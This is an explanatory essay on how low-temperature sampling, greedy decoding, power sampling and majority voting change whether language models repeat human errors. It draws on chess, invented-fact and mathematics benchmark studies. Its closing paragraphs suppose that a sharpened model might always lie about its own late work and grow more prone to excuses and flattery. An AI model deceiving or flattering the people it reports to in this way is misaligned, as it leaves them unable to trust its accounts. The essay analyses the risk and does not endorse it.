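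*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings could not have changed a multiple-choice result if the total probability of the unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two listed ones. For example, if a model gives "Canada" 60% and "United States" 15%, the remaining 25% can't close the 45-point gap, even if all of it belongs to other names for the United States. In the table above, "Canada" leads "United States" by only 5 points, and the other names for the United States have a total of 40%. Adding up the wordings of each answer before choosing would put the United States first, by 60% to 25%.

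## When sharpening removes human errors

Greedy decoding picked "Canada" in the survey because people worded the right answer in several ways but the wrong answer in only one way. Often, though, people who get something right give the same answer while the others make different mistakes, and sharpening then favours the right answer.

Suppose three people answer the same question many times. Each gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. A model that learns from all three, and can't tell who is writing, learns the pooled frequencies of their answers. If each person gives a different wrong answer, the right answer has 40% and each wrong answer has 20%. If all three give the same wrong answer, it has 60% and the right answer has 40%. The table shows how often the model is right.

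| Decoding rule | Three different errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Sampling at T = 0.2 | 91% | 12% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at T = 1 keeps the human error rate of 60% in both cases. Greedy decoding lowers it to 0% in one case and raises it to 100% in the other.

The improvement depends on pooling different people's answers. A greedy copy of any one of these people would always give the wrong answer that person gives 60% of the time. The same would happen if the model could identify the writer from a username or stylistic habit, because it would then predict that person's errors instead of the group's.

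### Beating the best teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when an imitation model can do better than every expert it learned from. In their setting there are k experts, and one of them, chosen at random, answers each question in the training data. A perfect model learns the average of the experts' probabilities. If R is the average reward and fᵢ is expert i, sampling from the model at T = 1 earns

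R(model) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed its largest value. If three experts are right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the equal-rate argument implies that a model imitating them is right 50% of the time.

Lowering the temperature can remove human errors because it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, which works like a vote among the experts the model imitates. Each expert splits one vote among the options according to their own probabilities, and the option with the largest total wins. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model beats the best expert under greedy decoding, it also does so when sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

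Sharpening must remove human errors in at least two situations. In one, a single expert guesses at random some of the time and is otherwise right. If there are ten options and the expert guesses 80% of the time, the right answer has a probability of 0.2 + 0.08 = 28% and each wrong answer has 8%, so a greedy copy is always right. In the other, each expert is perfect in one field and guesses at random elsewhere, so the greedy copy is right in every field.

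The proofs use an unusual definition of temperature, which divides the probabilities, rather than their logarithms, by T before taking exponentials. This turns a 70 to 30 split into about 60 to 40 even at T = 1. It still approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero, so the result about sufficiently low temperatures still holds. But the proofs don't show how much a moderate setting such as T = 0.5 would help.

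### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained several models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move, each using only games by players rated below some limit. The models received the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strength settings.

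The models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at T = 0.001, which is nearly greedy. They therefore played better than anyone in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data at any temperature.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the first of these models had played at T = 0.001. For each position, they used Stockfish to compare the move played with 100 alternative moves sampled at T = 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to 39.95%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, where it could exceed 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves but blunder at critical moments, and that different players make different blunders.

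Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The model was still not a strong player. Some of the gain may come from removing the model's own errors rather than the players', since it had to learn the rules from the moves alone and could attempt illegal ones.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy version of one rated 2000, in the way that a player rated 1000 is of one rated 1500. Better players make fewer random blunders, and their remaining errors may be misjudgements that they share. In support, the researchers found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. Lower variation could reflect agreement on bad moves as well as good ones, though, and the measure covers mainly openings and endgames, because most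 middlegame positions occur only once.

The same effect is unwanted in Maia, a family of chess bots from 2020. Its developers trained each bot to predict the moves of players at one level, including their mistakes, so that people could practise against a humanlike opponent. Each bot plays the move it assigns the highest probability, which makes it stronger than the players it learned from, according to the project's documentation.

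### When errors are independent

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that low-temperature sampling can beat the experts as long as their errors are uncorrelated, a condition the three-person example depends on. They tested this with facts about invented people and places, which the model could not already know. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief in place of each fact it didn't know. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts wrote.

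With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the greedy model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different false ones. At T = 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

The errors in the experiment are independent by design. Abreu and colleagues concede that real non-experts "often share their misconceptions about a topic", so a majority vote isn't always reliable. They describe another way for a model to surpass its sources, which works even at T = 1 if people write mostly about what they know.

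Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, a model that imitates this text perfectly and is sampled at T = 1 is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. This doesn't contradict the result of Zhang and colleagues, because they assumed that every expert answers every kind of question equally often. It is also consistent with the equal-rate argument, since the human-written text is itself right 78% of the time.

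### Sharpening a model's reasoning

Most recent work on sharpening concerns mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Karan and Du tried to sample from the power distribution, which sharpens whole outputs, with an exponent of 4. Their method writes a block of text, then repeatedly picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It decides whether to keep each new version by a probabilistic rule that favours versions to which the model assigns higher probability. In their settings, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

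Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with a program that samples several continuations of each promising candidate and uses them to estimate the correction factor between temperature sampling and the power distribution. It ran up to about ten times faster than rewriting. They compared both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

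| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sampling at T = 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 67.0% | 74.2% | 28.2% |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues | 70.8% | 75.6% | 34.9% |
| Further training with rewards for correct mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

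None of the sharpening methods used information about which answers were correct. They improved accuracy only because the model's more probable answers were more often correct. On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy by 13 points, compared with 21 for power sampling.

These gains show that a large share of the errors, whatever their origin, were not among the model's most probable choices. They don't measure how many human errors sharpening removed, because a base model at T = 1 also makes mistakes of its own, including stray tokens that can spoil a long calculation, and nobody knows how often the writers of its training text would have solved these problems.

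Ji and colleagues also give an example in which a low temperature makes a model use the worse of two methods more often. Given 2 + 2, the model plans its answer 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. At T = 0.25, the model guesses 84% of the time. The power distribution with an exponent of 4 reduces guessing to 45%, because the probability of guessing is split between two possible answers.

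Yet greedy decoding would be right every time in this example, because it always guesses and "4" is the likelier guess. If guesses were right only 45% of the time, greedy decoding would always be wrong. Whether a bad habit's most common result is correct therefore matters more than the habit itself.

### Does the power distribution deserve the credit?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers don't reach the power distribution in a realistic amount of computing time. They found that Karan and Du's method becomes a hill climber that keeps almost any rewrite that has a higher probability. A third method, Power-SMC, extends many candidate answers at once, dropping weak ones and duplicating strong ones. In one run with 64 candidates, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings.

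Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution itself by training models to produce it directly, a method they call Power-RLOO. They compared it with best-of-N, which samples N answers at a low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | Phi-3.5-mini, post-trained |
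|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Sampling at T = 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Power-RLOO | training failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Talwar and colleagues conclude that best-of-N does as well as power sampling, and therefore that the gains come from selecting probable answers. Their results only partly support this. Best-of-N trailed Power-SMC by about three points on two of the three models, although a variant that also duplicates strong candidates during generation came within about a point on all three. On GPQA, Power-RLOO beat best-of-N on both models where its training worked (41.0% to 36.5% and 29.2% to 28.7%), although they write that best-of-N did better.

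The stronger finding is that sharpening can be harmful when it closely matches the true power distribution. The base model's training failed because its answers became far too short, as one would expect from the earlier results on empty modes. The approximate samplers avoided this because they never got close enough to that distribution.

In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had more success training the same kind of sharpening into a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 66.8% of 250 MATH500 problems with one answer each, and 79.2% when a sampler compared sixteen candidates. After training, it solved 78.4% with one answer each. Their method includes a correction that stops answers from gaining weight by ending early, so the result does not contradict Talwar and colleagues' warning about the uncorrected distribution.

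Like the post-training described earlier, this method builds the sharpening into the model's weights. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated that in one smaller model, the method had roughly doubled the log-odds between tokens in the model's own answers, which is about the same as halving the temperature.

Lowering the temperature may help little if training has already sharpened the model. Ji and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.25 reduced the MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model trained with rewards for correct answers, from 49.2% to 41.2%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the same model at the same temperature and found no change.

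Sharpening can also discard right answers that a model gives only rarely. Talwar and colleagues let a model attempt each problem many times and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. Mild sharpening, with an exponent of 1.5, increased that share, but stronger sharpening reduced it.

### Greedy decoding on benchmarks

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares greedy decoding with the average result of many samples on seven benchmarks. The models are now old, but the comparison covers several kinds of task. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to everyday requests. Each cell gives the greedy score first and the sampling average second.

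| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5, 31.8 | 67.6, 64.4 | 26.8, 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 67.7, 48.2 | 83.5, 72.0 | 18.2, 19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6, 84.1 | 84.5, 83.8 | 49.6, 50.1 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most tasks, with the widest margin in programming, where one wrong token can break a program. Sampling did slightly better on AlpacaEval for most models. Many AlpacaEval requests are open-ended, so they have no single right answer for greedy decoding to recover. The decoding method usually made little difference on multiple-choice questions, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about three points higher with sampling.

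The gaps show that sharpening improves accuracy across several model families when a task has definite answers, and that GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, gained least. Because these models are post-trained, we can't infer from the gaps what greedy decoding does to human error rates.

Greedy decoding can also give a different final answer than a majority vote over samples would. In one GSM8K problem that Song and colleagues describe, Qwen2-7B-Instruct was right under greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples. A majority vote over those samples would have failed if many of the wrong answers agreed.

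### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting over sampled answers, also called self-consistency, counts all lines of reasoning that reach the same answer together, so a right answer does not lose because people word it differently. But voting makes an error more likely when most samples share it. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote of 15 samples about 21%, and a vote of 101 samples about 2%.

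Real test sets mix questions on which the right answer is the model's most common answer with questions on which it isn't. In *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows, because extra votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Ji and colleagues found that voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 17 points on MATH500 but by less than half a point on GPQA. The model's GPQA accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its samples barely favored the right answers overall and voting could add little.

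Voting can also make a shared error permanent. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues mention training methods that reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. When the majority answer is wrong, this reward pushes the model further towards the error.

TruthfulQA (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, tests models for errors that people share. Its 817 questions invite popular falsehoods, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, which makes sense if they were better at predicting what people write.

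The main TruthfulQA results used greedy decoding, but they can't show how much it contributed to the false answers. Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because GPT-3 had already got them wrong, and they didn't measure how often people repeat each falsehood. A proper test would need that rate, the probability the model assigns to the falsehood, and how often the model produces it under several decoding rules.

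Later results suggest that training is the way to fix such errors. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that post-training improved it greatly. If the model's most likely answer is false, lowering the temperature can only make that answer more common, whereas post-training can change which answer is most likely.

### Which human failings are scattered?

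Typing errors, slips in long calculations and chess blunders are mostly scattered, because there are many ways to make them and each is rare in any given context. Sharpening should remove most of these. Misconceptions and stereotypes are shared, because people learn them from each other. Some errors of reasoning are also shared. For example, when people are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, those who get the ball's price wrong usually answer 10 cents instead of 5.

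The experiments on sharpening measure accuracy on chess moves, facts and exam answers. They don't measure failures to live by one's own values, so whether sharpening removes those failures has to be judged by reasoning about how they are distributed.

Some human errors are rare in any given situation. Most people who receive a rude message don't reply with a threat, even if nearly everyone has lost their temper at some point. Greedy decoding would remove such lapses wherever a civil reply is the most common one, and the model could then behave better than any of the people it learned from. Cruelty and theft are probably also rare in most contexts.

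Other failures are common because the same temptation affects everyone. The seventy employees who said their reports were "almost" ready all told their manager the same lie, because they all wanted to avoid the same awkward conversation and "almost" was the easiest way to do it. Convenient excuses, flattery and putting off unpleasant work may all follow this pattern. If so, sharpening would make them more common.

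Greedy decoding can also favor failures to act, because there is only one way to do nothing. Suppose 30% of people who receive an appeal from a charity they believe in ignore it, while 70% give money, with 10% choosing each of seven amounts. A greedy model that chooses among these eight actions in a single step always ignores the appeal, because that is the most common action. If it first chooses whether to give and then chooses an amount, it always gives.

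People tend to recommend better behaviour than they practise. Suppose 90% of employees would advise a colleague to be honest about a late report, but only 30% are honest about their own. A model that samples at T = 1 reproduces both rates. Under greedy decoding, it always recommends honesty when someone asks for advice, but always lies when its own report is late.
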